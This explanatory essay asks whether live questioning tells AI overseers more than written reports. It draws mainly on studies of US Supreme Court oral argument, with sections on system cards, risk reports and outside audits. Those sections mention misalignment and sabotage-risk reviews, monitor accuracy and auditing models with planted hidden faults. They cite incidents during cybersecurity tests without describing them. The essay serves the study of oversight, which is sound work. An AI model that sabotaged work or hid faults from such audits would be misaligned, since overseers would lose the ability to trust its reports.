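# Does live questioning tell human overseers of AI more than written reports do?

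## What does it mean for live questioning to reveal more than a written report?

People who oversee artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn about them mainly by reading written reports and by questioning the systems or the people who built them. A written report is a fixed document that the reader cannot question. Questioning is live when the questioner chooses each question after getting the earlier answers. It can take place in a meeting or by letter, as long as the questioner can follow up on a poor answer.

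An overseer has a fixed number of hours to divide between reading reports and asking questions. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued a *Risk Report* in August 2026 with a chapter of more than sixty pages on misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their makers did not intend). A reviewer with two working days could read that chapter closely and check its claims against the tests behind them, or skim it in a morning and spend the remaining day and a half asking Anthropic's staff about the passages that looked weakest. It is not obvious which plan would give the reviewer a more accurate picture.

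### How a Supreme Court case runs

The US Supreme Court is a useful comparison because, in case after case, the same nine justices read written arguments, ask questions, and then vote. Most of its cases are appeals, in which the petitioner asks the Court to overturn a lower court's decision and the respondent defends it. According to U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures*, four of the nine justices must vote to take a case. The petitioner then files a brief (a written argument), and the respondent files one in return. Each side may add a shorter reply, and the federal government or outside groups may also submit briefs. Law clerks, most of them recent graduates, help the justices prepare questions.

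At the oral argument that follows, each side's lawyer has about half an hour and spends most of it answering the justices. They tend to ask questions that came up in their reading and have little wish to hear the briefs again. Within days the justices meet in private, without clerks or staff. They speak and vote in order of seniority, starting with the chief justice. On rare occasions, according to U.S. Courts, a justice switches sides after reading the draft opinions, and in a close case the switch can reverse the result.

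Epstein, Landes and Posner (2010), in *Inferring the Winning Party in the Supreme Court*, describe discussion among appellate judges as usually brief, even perfunctory, so there is little debate between the hearing and the vote. They also argue that a justice who seems to have decided before the hearing has only a "prior probability" of voting for one side, which oral argument can still shift. A researcher can therefore observe something close to the sequence an AI overseer would follow: a view formed from documents, an hour of questions, then a verdict. The match is imperfect because the justices also discuss cases with their clerks before they vote.

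The U.S. Supreme Court now spends less time hearing oral argument and more time reading briefs than it once did. Corley and Feldman (2023), in *Does Quality Matter?*, recount that the Court did not require briefs until 1821, and that the lawyers in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) argued for six days. As the number of cases grew, the justices could no longer sit through hearings that long. The Court came to rely on briefs partly because justices can read them anywhere, at any hour, and can share the work with clerks.

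Chief Justice John Roberts and the late Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg also told an interviewer that briefs matter more than oral argument. Carter Phillips, a lawyer who has argued more than 80 cases before the Court, attributed 99.9 percent of the decision to the briefs. These accounts may be unreliable, because people often misjudge what changed their minds. Even if briefs do matter more overall, oral argument could still matter a good deal, for example by deciding one case in ten.

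### Reports and audits of AI systems

For AI, the nearest thing to a brief is the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, covers tests of whether the model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, how well it can attack computer systems, and how well its safeguards hold. The card also contains verdicts, such as Anthropic's decision to raise its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. A reader may want to know how much worse those incidents would have had to be for the rating to move again, but can't find out by rereading the card if the answer isn't there.

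A risk report is a longer argument about danger and can cover several models at once. Anthropic's August report first sets out threat models (accounts of how harm could come about). It then lists numbered claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, followed by limitations and an overall rating.

An audit is an examination of a model or its developer by people who did not build the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term for outside assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices. Auditors may rely on documents, questioning or both. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, used both for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It read unredacted internal material and asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions that METR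 expected its assessment to depend on. It then followed up on particular statements, asking for example how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors. Anthropic answered some questions in writing, and its staff answered others on calls.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came two weeks later, as part of a project in which Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. A difference between their findings cannot be attributed to questioning, because the reviews cover different sections of the report and the fuller access in the second project included more material to read.

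AI companies are starting to give outside evaluators fuller access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. An evaluator inside a company can read more documents and ask more questions than one outside, which makes it harder to decide how to divide time between the two.

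An overseer of AI probably has more to gain from asking questions than a Supreme Court justice does. A justice reads briefs by two opponents, each with a strong motive to expose the gaps in the other's case, while a system card usually has no opposing brief. Justices also decide an appeal on the lower court's record, so a lawyer at oral argument can explain the facts but can seldom add to them. An engineer at an AI company, however, may know of a test result that nobody wrote down. Questions might therefore be very useful in an AI audit even if they add little at the Supreme Court.

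### Defining added information

Added information is the gain in accuracy that live questioning brings over the same person's judgment from the documents alone, for equal time spent:

added information = accuracy with documents and questioning − accuracy with documents alone

Suppose a reviewer must say whether each of 100 AI systems is sound or faulty, and has ten hours for each. The reviewer gets 70 right by reading reports for all ten hours, and 76 right by reading for seven hours and asking questions live for three. Accuracy here is the share of judgments that match the truth, so live questioning raises accuracy by 6 percentage points, and that gain is the added information.

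The condition about equal time matters because extra reading could also improve the reviewer's judgments. Suppose a reviewer makes 67 correct judgments before the questions and 76 after them, but three more hours with the documents would have added 3 without any questions. Someone who compared only the before and after scores would credit questioning with all 9 points instead of 6.

Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, has a related quantity, conditional mutual information:

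I(T; A | D) = H(T | D) − H(T | D, A)

T is the truth (sound or faulty), A is the set of answers and D is the documents. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. The quantity is the uncertainty about the truth that remains after someone reads the documents, minus the uncertainty that remains after they also hear the answers, averaged over all possible answers. If the documents leave the odds even, and the answers point to the right verdict 80 percent of the time for sound and faulty systems alike, uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.72, so the answers add about 0.28 bits. If the developer's staff merely repeat the report, however fluently, the answers add zero bits.

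This quantity and the gain in accuracy can come apart, and the reasons bear on how to read any experiment on questioning.

The formula assumes an ideal listener who gives each answer exactly the weight it deserves, so the quantity can never fall below zero. But real people can become less accurate when they believe a confident wrong answer.

Answers can also carry information without changing any verdict. Suppose that 90 of 100 systems are sound, and that developers give evasive answers about 20 percent of the sound systems and 60 percent of the faulty ones. Then 24 developers are evasive, and 18 of them have sound systems. "Sound" is still the best guess for every system, so the reviewer gets 90 right with or without the questions. But the reviewer has learned something (about 0.05 bits per system), because a quarter of the systems with evasive developers are faulty, compared with about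 one in twenty of the rest. A score based on the reviewer's stated probabilities would reflect this, but a score based only on yes-or-no verdicts would not.

Questioning can also help a reviewer reach the right verdict when the formula gives zero. D stands for everything in the documents, including pages the reviewer never reached. If a reviewer stopped at page 40 and an engineer points to a decisive sentence on page 60, the formula gives zero because that sentence was already in D, but the reviewer may now reach the right verdict. The question has worked as a fast search of the report, which is a real benefit for an overseer short of time, though a better index might provide it with less effort.

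The formula also shows where the live part enters. With two answers, the total splits in two:

I(T; A₁, A₂ | D) = I(T; A₁ | D) + I(T; A₂ | D, A₁)

The last term is what the second answer adds once the reviewer has the documents and the first answer. In live questioning, the reviewer can aim the second question at whatever the first answer left open, which isn't possible in a fixed questionnaire because the second question is written before the first answer is known. METR's checklist was a fixed questionnaire, and its later requests for detail were live questioning. If follow-up has a special value, it comes from choosing a second question whose answer adds more.

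### Four claims about questioning

Writers on oral argument and on AI oversight can slide between four claims that need quite different evidence:

1. The questions predict the questioner's decision.
2. The answers change the decision.
3. The answers make the decision more accurate.
4. The questioning is worth its cost.

To test whether questions predict verdicts, a researcher only needs to count the questions and compare the counts with the verdicts. Epstein and colleagues found, for instance, that the side that gets more questions at the Supreme Court tends to lose. To show that answers change decisions, the researcher must know or estimate what the person would have decided without them. To show that answers make decisions more accurate, the researcher must also know the truth. To show that live questioning is worth doing, the researcher needs all of this and the cost of the questioning.

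The way an inspector questions developers can predict her verdicts without making them more accurate. Suppose she judges 100 AI systems and would get 70 right from the files alone, whether she read for seven hours or ten. She reads for seven hours, decides on her verdicts, and spends the other three questioning the developers. She asks thirty questions of each developer whose system she plans to reject and ten of each of the others, and no answer changes her mind. Someone who counted the questions could predict every verdict, but she still gets only 70 right, so the questioning added no information.

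If the answers lead her to reverse 20 verdicts, 10 from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, the questioning has changed her decisions, but she still has 70 right. Her accuracy rises only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes. With 14 corrections and 6 new mistakes, she would have 78 right.

Whether those eight extra correct verdicts justify the questioning also depends on what the equal-time rule leaves out. The rule accounts for the inspector's hours, but not for the hours of the developers' staff or the risk in what they disclose. Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Avoiding eight mistakes would be worth the added time and risk if each mistake meant the release of a dangerous model, but not if each meant a badly worded warning label.

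The court evidence can bear directly on prediction. It can also bear on whether answers change decisions, but this is harder to study because the justices do not vote on the outcome between reading the briefs and hearing the lawyers, so researchers must estimate what the briefs alone would have produced. The evidence cannot measure accuracy, because a vote is a decision and not a known truth. Epstein and colleagues stress that no objective method of inquiry can settle many of the cases that reach appeal courts, so those cases have no agreed T to put into the formula. A researcher can use the vote as T, but the result then measures how well the answers predict the vote, and a misleading answer that won over five justices would count as highly informative.

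AI oversight has a partial advantage here, because a researcher can plant a hidden fault in a model and know the right answer before the auditors begin. Ratings of catastrophic risk are more like votes, with no known answer to check them against. In 2025, after a long exchange of questions and answers, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low. Their agreement is some evidence that the rating was right, but it could not be checked in the way that an audit for a planted fault can.

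## Do the justices' questions predict their votes?

Before he joined the Supreme Court, John Roberts counted the questions the justices had asked in 28 oral arguments, 14 from the 1980 term and 14 from the 2003 term. In 24 of them, or 86 percent, the losing side had received more questions. As Epstein and colleagues recount, Roberts concluded that the secret of advocacy was to "get the Court to ask your opponent more questions."

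*Inquiring Minds Want to Know* (Johnson, Black and colleagues, 2009) describes two other small counts. Sarah Shullman scored the questions in ten arguments from the 2002 term from most helpful to most hostile, and found that the losing side tended to get more questions and more hostile ones. Lawrence Wrightsman looked at 24 cases from the 2004 term and concluded that the number of questions alone was an unreliable predictor, though it might work better combined with the number of hostile questions. Both samples are so small that a few unusual cases could change the result.

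### Counting questions in 2,952 cases

Epstein and colleagues ran the test on 2,952 cases from the 1979 to 2007 terms. A computer program counted the questions in each transcript and the words in them, since one justice may ask a single long question where another asks three short ones. "Question" here means any remark from the bench. Johnson and colleagues note that the transcripts label everything a justice says the same way, including Justice Stephen Breyer's "Sorry, I have laryngitis. Can you hear me all right?" The justices spoke about 112 times per case, nearly twice a minute, and divided their questions almost evenly, averaging 56.1 to the petitioner and 56.4 to the respondent.

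Petitioners won 62 percent of these cases. This is the base rate, or how often an outcome occurs across all the cases. Petitioners won 71 percent of the time when they received fewer questions than respondents, and 53 percent when they received more. Counting words instead of questions widens the gap a little, to 72 and 50 percent.

Roberts was right that the side with more questions does worse. But the petitioner wins most cases either way, 71 percent when it gets fewer questions and 53 percent when it gets more. A forecaster who knows only which side got more questions would therefore do best to pick the petitioner every time. That forecaster would be right in 62 percent of cases, the same as someone who skipped the hearing and always picked the petitioner.

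Always predicting that the side asked fewer questions will win does worse than that. This rule is right in 71 percent of one kind of case and 47 percent of the other. The two kinds are about equally common, so it is right 59 percent of the time overall.

By the entropy formula, the question count carries some information about the winner. When the petitioner has a 62 percent chance of winning, the uncertainty is 0.96 bits. It falls to 0.87 bits if the petitioner got fewer questions and rises to almost 1 bit if the petitioner got more, since the chance of winning is then 53 percent. On average, knowing which side got more questions removes about 0.025 bits, less than 3 percent of the uncertainty. Word counts remove about 0.04 bits. As with the evasive developers in the earlier example, the odds change, but the best guess is still that the petitioner will win.

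In the full sample, the loser received more questions in about 59 percent of cases, so Roberts's figure of 86 percent greatly overstates how well question counts predict the winner. If 59 percent was also the true rate in the terms he sampled, the loser would have received more questions in at least 24 of 28 randomly drawn cases only about once in 400 draws. The cases he chose, the first and last of each argument session, may be unusual, or he may have counted differently.

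### Why a strong association can make a weak forecast

Epstein and colleagues found a highly significant link between questions and outcomes, which means that chance alone would almost never produce one so strong. But with a very large sample, even a weak link can be highly significant, so significance alone doesn't show that questions are a good guide to who will win a particular case.

When the petitioner won, the respondent had received an average of 4.5 more questions than the petitioner. When the respondent won, the petitioner had received 6.6 more. The average gap therefore differs by about 11 questions depending on who won. But the gap also varies a great deal for other reasons. Johnson and colleagues, whose cases overlap with these, found that its standard deviation (a measure of spread) was about 25 questions. Two bell curves with that spread and centers 11 questions apart share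 more than 80 percent of their area, so either side could easily win a case in which the petitioner received eight extra questions.

Averages over 2,952 cases vary much less than single cases do. The margin of error on the 11-question shift is only about two questions either way, so the shift is clearly not chance. In a sample of 50 cases, the margin would be about 14 questions, and the same shift could be due to chance.

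Large gaps are more telling than small ones. To estimate by how much, Epstein and colleagues used a logit model, an equation for the odds of an outcome:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a − 0.019 × (questions to petitioner) + 0.019 × (questions to respondent) + other factors

P is the petitioner's chance of winning, and a is a constant. Each extra question to the petitioner multiplies its odds of winning by about 0.98. One question makes little difference, but the effect compounds. When both sides get the same number of questions, the petitioner wins about 63 percent of the time, which is odds of 1.7 to 1. Twenty-five extra questions multiply those odds by about 0.62, leaving the two sides nearly even. Epstein and colleagues calculate that when the respondent gets 56 questions, the petitioner's chance of winning is 0.52 if it gets 81 questions and 0.33 if it gets 125.

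On these figures, the respondent becomes the more likely winner only when the petitioner gets about 28 more questions than the respondent. If the gaps in question counts follow a bell curve, gaps that large occur in roughly one case in eight. Even then, the respondent wins only slightly more than half the time, so a forecaster who knew the exact gap in every case would be right less than 2 percentage points more often than one who always picked the petitioner.

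Some hearings justify a confident prediction. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the petitioner's chance of winning falls to 0.39 when the petitioner is asked 50 more questions than the respondent, and to 0.18 when the difference is 94, the largest in their data. But a difference of 50 or more against the petitioner should occur in only about one case in forty.

A forecaster who can choose which cases to predict can take advantage of this. Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Court for the *New York Times*, made specific predictions after oral argument in 16 cases from the 2002 term. She did better than a computer model and a group of legal experts who were forecasting the whole term. But as Johnson and colleagues note, she made predictions only when she felt "very sure", and nobody knows how she would have done on the other cases.

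Question counts are least useful in close cases, where a good forecast would help most. Epstein and colleagues found that petitioners who won 9–0 had received an average of 51.4 questions, and their opponents 59.0. When petitioners won 5–4, each side had averaged 57.5. When respondents won 5–4, petitioners had averaged 60.8 and respondents 59.8. Presumably the totals even out because each lawyer in a close case faces four or five unsympathetic justices.

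Some justices' questions help predict their own votes. Epstein and colleagues could match each justice's questions to that justice's vote for the 2004 to 2007 terms, because by then the transcripts named the speaker. When Roberts, who became chief justice in that period, voted for the respondent, he had asked the petitioner 5.5 more questions on average. But Anthony Kennedy, the swing justice whose vote was most useful to predict, did not question the side he voted against more heavily. Clarence Thomas questioned only one petitioner and four respondents in 229 cases. Both men's votes tended to go the way their colleagues' questions suggested, though this link was weaker than the usual one between a justice's own questions and vote.

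### What a forecaster already knows before the hearing

A question count might predict votes only because it reflects something already known before the argument. For example, the federal government wins more often than other parties, and the justices may question its opponents more. Epstein and colleagues therefore controlled for whether the government was a party, the area of law and the term. For 2,507 cases up to the 2001 term, they also controlled for amicus briefs, which outsiders file in support of one side. The figures for questions barely changed. The link between questions and votes also remained when they added the ideology of the median justice and of the lower court's decision.

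In the same equations, a supporting brief from the solicitor general, who represents the federal government before the Court, raises the petitioner's estimated odds roughly as much as 35 fewer questions would. Most hearings don't produce a gap that large. The solicitor general may back petitioners who were already likely to win, since a lawyer who appears before the Court constantly benefits from a reputation for choosing well. Either way, the brief helps a forecaster, who can read it before anyone asks a question.

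Johnson and colleagues studied 2,086 cases from the 1979 to 1995 terms. Their equation included the difference in how many questions the justices asked each side, the ideology of the median justice, the direction of the lower court's decision and the outside briefs. It predicted the winner correctly in 66.2 percent of cases, or 67.5 percent when it used the number of words instead of questions. The reported reductions in error imply that always guessing the more common outcome would have been right about 60 percent of the time, so the gain is 6 or 7 points.

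Only part of that gain can be due to the questions. Johnson and colleagues do not report how well the equation would have done with the briefs and ideology alone. They also do not report testing it on new cases, and an equation nearly always does better on the cases used to fit it.

### Tone, pitch and wording

A count of questions does not distinguish friendly ones from damaging ones, so several researchers have tried to measure how the justices speak as well as how much.

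Ryan Black and colleagues (2011) counted pleasant and unpleasant words in the justices' questions from 1979 to 2008. According to Dickinson's *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2023), they found that a party's chance of winning rose by about 20 percent when the Court used more unpleasant language toward the opposing party. Their model correctly predicted about 73 percent of individual votes, but it also used question counts and ideology, so that figure does not show how well tone alone predicts votes.

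A later test was less encouraging. Dietrich, Enos and Sen (2018), in *Emotional Arousal Predicts Voting on the U.S. Supreme Court*, tried to predict votes from counts of positive and negative words alone, using three dictionaries. Two of the dictionaries beat the base rate by less than one percentage point, and the third fell about 8 points short of it. The test did not exactly repeat the earlier work, because the researchers could not obtain the original dictionary and had to build an approximation (*Supporting Information for Emotional Arousal Predicts Voting on the Supreme Court*).

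Dietrich and colleagues mainly studied pitch. When people are agitated, their muscles tighten, including those of the vocal cords, and the pitch of their voices rises, often without their noticing. The researchers collected recordings of 1,773 cases from 1982 to 2014 and compared each justice's pitch with that justice's average. Elena Kagan, for example, averages about 172 hertz, and a question at 200 hertz is one standard deviation above that. They then subtracted each justice's average pitch toward the respondent from the justice's average toward the petitioner.

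A justice who spoke to both sides at the same pitch had a 55 percent chance of voting for the petitioner. When the justice's pitch toward the petitioner was one standard deviation higher, that chance was 7 percentage points lower. Pitch alone correctly predicted 57.5 percent of votes, compared with a base rate of 54.9 percent.

Dietrich and colleagues also named the winner in 66.6 percent of cases from pitch alone. They compare this with an algorithm that used 95 variables and got 64.8 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. The more important comparison is with the petitioners' win rate, which was about 69 percent in the 2004 to 2007 terms, according to Epstein and colleagues. If the rate was similar across the recordings, neither method picked winners better than always naming the petitioner would have.

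Dickinson went further and used the justices' actual words. The data came from nearly 1,400 cases between 1998 and 2015. For each justice, Dickinson trained a separate support vector machine, a program that learns from examples to sort items into two classes, in this case votes for and against a party. The program received four kinds of information about the justice's questions:

- how many there were and how long they ran
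- how early they came and how many the justice asked in a row
- how positive or negative they were
- how often each phrase of one to five words appeared in them, out of some 15 million distinct phrases

Dickinson trained each program on nine tenths of the data, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had been used for testing. Together the programs predicted 73.2 percent of votes correctly, against a base rate of 60.7 percent, the largest gain in any of these studies.

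No single kind of information did nearly as well. Predictions from question counts alone were 57.7 percent accurate, worse than always picking the petitioner. Timing and tone each reached about 62 percent, and phrases reached 64.4 percent. Phrases linked to opposite votes could be very similar. Ruth Bader Ginsburg tended to ask "would you clarify one thing?" of lawyers she would vote against, and "may I ask you to clarify?" of those she would support. But with 15 million phrases and so few cases, some contrasts like this will appear by chance.

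The 12.5-point gain is not a reliable measure of the hearing's value. Some of the most predictive phrases are lawyers' surnames, and the programs also took account of which side was the petitioner. Both facts appear on the cover of a brief. Dickinson also notes that another group reached 72 percent using a database of case facts, such as the legal issue and the lower court's decision, with nothing from the hearing. The two studies cover different periods, so their scores can't be compared directly, but a model can reach the low seventies without the questions.

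The programs' accuracy also varied between justices. They got 87 percent of William Rehnquist's votes right and 85 percent of Sandra Day O'Connor's, but only 60 percent of Roberts's and 52 percent of Sonia Sotomayor's, both below the base rates for those justices. Dickinson attributes this partly to the amount of training data, but Rehnquist and O'Connor each took part in fewer of the cases than Roberts did, so that can't be the whole explanation. Most of the tests also let a program learn from later cases as well as earlier ones, which made them easier than forecasting an undecided case.

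The table sets each result beside its base rate. The first row is calculated from the win rates above.

| Study | Information used | Forecast | Correct | Base rate | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Which side got fewer questions | Winner | 59% | 62% | −3 |
| Johnson and colleagues | Question gap, ideology, outside briefs | Winner | 66.2% | about 60% | +6 |
| Johnson and colleagues | Word gap, ideology, outside briefs | Winner | 67.5% | about 60% | +7 |
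| Dietrich and colleagues | Pitch | Votes | 57.5% | 54.9% | +2.6 |
| Dickinson | Question counts and length | Votes | 57.7% | 60.7% | −3.0 |
| Dickinson | Phrases | Votes | 64.4% | 60.7% | +3.7 |
| Dickinson | All four kinds of information | Votes | 73.2% | 60.7% | +12.5 |

### The 2025–26 term

Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, examines the same question for the latest term, using 56 signed decisions in cases argued between October 2025 and April 2026, with 495 individual votes. Feldman compares several measures of questioning with ideology scores, with models that combine the two, and with simple rules such as always predicting that the petitioner will win. He puts the petitioners' historical win rate at 66 percent or more, and mentions a theory that the justices have more to gain by overturning a decision than by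 upholding it.

Three cases from the term show that hearings vary in how well they predict rulings. After the argument in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to let police use geofence warrants, which demand location data for the phones in a given area. The Court then ruled 6–3 that the government had carried out a search when it acquired Okello Chatrie's location records, a result that one account called somewhat surprising. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, reporters at the hearing correctly expected the conservative majority to weaken the Voting Rights Act. Reporters at the *Trump v. Barbara* hearing also correctly predicted a likely defeat for the president's attempt to restrict birthright citizenship. But the *Washington Post* had already rated the administration's chances as extremely low in an analysis published before that argument, so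 the questions mostly confirmed what people expected.

Feldman also distinguishes predicting votes from predicting winners. In a 5–4 case, a model can get eight of the nine votes right and still predict the wrong winner if its one mistake is about a justice in the majority.

One term is a small sample for comparing methods. If petitioners win 66 percent of the time, someone who always picks the petitioner should get about 37 of 56 cases right, give or take three or four. Another method would need to get about 44 right, or 79 percent, to do clearly better. None of the methods for predicting winners in the earlier studies came close to 79 percent.

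### Judges' questions at the European Court of Human Rights

In *LaCour!*, Held and Habernal (2023) looked for a similar pattern at the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court publishes videos of its hearings but no transcripts, so Held and Habernal used speech recognition to transcribe 154 hearings from 2012 to 2021, and assistants corrected the judges' parts by hand. The researchers then took 455 questions and trained language models to predict, from the wording alone, whether the judge who asked each question would later write a dissent, a concurring opinion (one that agrees with the result but adds separate reasons), or neither.

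The models had little success predicting votes from the justices' questions. When Held and Habernal left out the concurring opinions, the best model scored 58 percent on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the two remaining groups. Blind guessing should score about 50 percent on that measure, although the study's random baseline scored only 36. With all three groups included, the best score was 35 percent, compared with the roughly 33 percent expected from guessing. The test sets held only 60 to 70 questions, so even the 58 percent could be partly luck.

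Held and Habernal contrast this with an American study whose model scored 85 percent using the words of Supreme Court justices, and they suggest that the language at the European hearings is less biased. But the American model classified partisanship, which it might have done by recognizing themes that a justice returns to across cases. Predicting a dissent also differs from predicting a vote for one side. A European judge who sides with the majority may have made that leaning obvious at the hearing, but Held and Habernal's test would still put the judge's question in the group with no opinion.

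The European court also runs its hearings differently. Both sides first deliver prepared speeches, and then the judges ask questions. In more recent hearings the lawyers usually get a short break before they reply, and judges can ask follow-up questions only in the latest ones. So for most of the period, the judges chose their questions before hearing any answers, which is closer to a fixed questionnaire than to live questioning.

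US Supreme Court justices can question a lawyer again as soon as an answer disappoints them, and they follow up more with the side they eventually vote against. Dickinson found that they asked that side an average of 2.59 questions in a row, compared with 2.25 for the side they voted for. In most of the European hearings, the judges had no chance to show this difference.

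## Do the questions test the lawyer's case or show the justice's own leaning?

A justice may keep questioning the same lawyer because the answers are poor, or because the justice doubted that side before the hearing. Epstein and colleagues consider both explanations and a third, that the justice is speaking to the other justices. The reason matters because live questioning adds information only if someone learns from the answers.

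### Three reasons to question one side more

Two of the explanations belong to what Epstein and colleagues call the legalistic theory, in which justices reason objectively about the law and leave politics aside. Suppose a justice asks a lawyer how far a proposed rule would reach and keeps asking because the answers are vague. The longer this goes on, the weaker the case looks, and the more likely the justice is to vote against it.

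Justice Ginsburg suggested the other legalistic explanation. A justice reads the briefs, comes to think that one side is weaker, and directs most of the questions at that side's lawyer to check whether the case is as weak as it seemed. The justice has doubts before asking the questions, and the answers can confirm or remove them.

In the realistic theory, justices often act strategically and politically, especially when the law doesn't settle a case. A justice may have decided before the hearing, perhaps as early as the vote to take the case. The questions then work like cross-examination, exposing holes in the lawyer's argument in front of eight colleagues and taking up time the lawyer could have used for better points. The hearing is also convenient, because the justices have to attend anyway and arguing through a lawyer is less awkward than arguing with a colleague directly. A junior justice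 who waits for the private conference will speak only after the senior justices have announced their votes.

| Explanation | Who learns | What they learn | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor answers | The questioner | How well the lawyer can defend the case | Questions pile up during the hearing, and liberal and conservative justices press the same lawyer |
| Testing a doubt | The questioner | Whether a doubt from the briefs holds up | The imbalance starts early, but good answers sometimes end it |
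| Persuasion | The other justices | The questioner's view and the arguments for it | Justices make statements and help the side they favor |

Justices can ask questions for different reasons in the same hearing. *The New Oral Argument* (Jacobi and Sag, 2019) quotes from the argument in *County of Los Angeles v. Mendez*, a case in which police entered a home without a warrant and shot Angel Mendez after he reached for a gun. Chief Justice Roberts asked Mendez's lawyer how the missing warrant had caused the shooting, and pressed him until Roberts himself admitted, "I'm asking the same thing over and over again." Justice Kagan then answered Roberts herself, saying that an unauthorized entry is more likely to provoke violence. "Counsel, if I could interrupt you to ask a question," Roberts said, and the courtroom laughed. Roberts's persistence looks like a response to poor answers, while Kagan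 was plainly trying to persuade him.

Epstein and colleagues did not expect their data to rule out either theory, and they conclude that both motives play a part. They also suggest that some justices may enjoy expressing their views in public, since the press reports what they say in court. Such a justice would question one side more even with nobody left to persuade.

### Do poor answers explain who gets the questions?

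A justice's politics affect how many questions the justice asks each side. Epstein and colleagues found that Ginsburg, Breyer and David Souter, all liberals, asked significantly fewer questions of petitioners arguing for a liberal result than of petitioners arguing for a conservative one. Roberts, Samuel Alito and Antonin Scalia asked fewer questions of petitioners arguing for a conservative result. All nine justices hear the same answers, so if poor answers alone drove the questions, liberal and conservative justices would tend to press the same lawyer. Politics may influence how justices read the briefs or which answers they find convincing.

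Justice Sotomayor has described a different habit. In 2011 she told one of the two researchers behind *The New Oral Argument* that she often has an idea of her vote from the briefs and then probes for weaknesses in the side she is likely to support. *The New Oral Argument* reports that she spoke an average of 353 words per case to the side she voted against and 174 to the side she voted for. The paper sorts her words by her final vote, so if she tested the side she favored and then switched, her words to that side count as words to the side she voted against. But if she usually said more to the side she first favored, she would have to switch in more than half of her cases to produce those averages, unless she talked far more in the cases where she switched. It is more likely that she mostly questions the side she already doubts.

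Her colleagues show the same pattern. Breyer averaged 558 words to the side he voted against and 201 to the other. Kennedy came closest to treating the two sides equally, with 177 and 119. These figures fit both testing and persuasion, since justices doing either would say more to the side they doubt.

The best evidence for the legalistic theory comes from cases involving the federal government. In Epstein and colleagues' statistical models, 25 extra questions to an ordinary petitioner go with a drop of about 38 percent in its odds of winning, compared with about 57 percent when the petitioner is the government. For respondents, the drops are 33 percent for an ordinary party and 61 percent for the government. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance.

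Epstein and colleagues suggest that the justices trust the solicitor general's office to be competent and honest. If one of its lawyers cannot dispel a doubt, there is probably no good reply, so heavy questioning is a very bad sign for the government. If the government's case looks strong, the justices see little need to probe. They do ask 4 or 5 percent fewer questions when the government is a party.

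This is a plausible guess, but justices trying to persuade their colleagues could produce the same numbers. Colleagues who trust the government by default are hard to turn against it, so the justices may question its lawyer heavily only when several of them have already decided to oppose it. To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to read the lawyer's answers and see whether the justices stopped asking after good answers and continued after bad ones.

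### More statements, but no more questions

A justice can try to persuade colleagues without asking a question, so Jacobi and Sag separated the justices' questions from their other remarks in more than 6,000 cases argued from 1960 to 2015. A computer program counted a remark as a question if it had a question mark in the transcript.

The justices asked about 75 questions per case throughout the period. Their other remarks rose from a little over 100 per case to almost 200, with a sharp jump around 1995. (These totals are much higher than in the earlier counts, so the research teams must have divided up the justices' speech differently.) Questions were already a minority of the justices' remarks before 1995, and by the end of the period they made up only a little more than a quarter.

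In *Gill v. Whitford*, a 2017 case about drawing election districts to favor one party, Justice Alito began by asking whether he could "say something", then changed that to "ask you a question". He spoke for more than two and a half minutes, and the lawyer replied, "Is there a question there, Your Honor?"

A question mark is only a rough guide to whether a justice wants information. "Tell me where that is in the record" is a request for a fact, though it has no question mark. But when Sotomayor asked a defendant's lawyer in *Dean v. United States*, a sentencing case, "And one day is a day of punishment, isn't it?", she knew the answer and was helping him make the point. Kagan later told the lawyer, "She was the one helping you," after he confused the two justices.

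The program also misses any question that someone cuts off before the question mark, which could inflate the count of statements. Interruptions increased over the period, but too little to explain the rise in statements. By 2015, lawyers and other justices were cutting a justice off about 36 more times per case than in 1994, while Jacobi and Sag estimate that, after allowing for other influences, comments rose by more than 100 per case.

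They attribute the change to political polarization, which became much more visible when Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995. In their statistical tests, the amount the justices spoke and the number of comments they made changed abruptly that year, but the number of questions did not. Epstein and colleagues instead link a similar jump to the arrival of Breyer, an unusually talkative justice, for the 1994 term. They also found the justices talked more as their caseload shrank, perhaps because they had more time to prepare.

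Breyer alone can't explain the increase. Jacobi and Sag found that the other liberal justices averaged 476 words per case from 1995 to 2015, whereas liberals had averaged 224 in the preceding 25 years. Still, the timing of the change doesn't establish its cause. The justices could be talking more because they hear fewer cases, rather than because they have become more partisan.

Which side received the new comments is better evidence of motive than when the increase began. After 1995, each justice made about seven more comments to a lawyer the justice would vote against and about four more to one the justice would vote for, so much of the increase was common to both sides. Some of the comments to the favored side were help of the kind Sotomayor gave, but others may reflect justices talking more in general.

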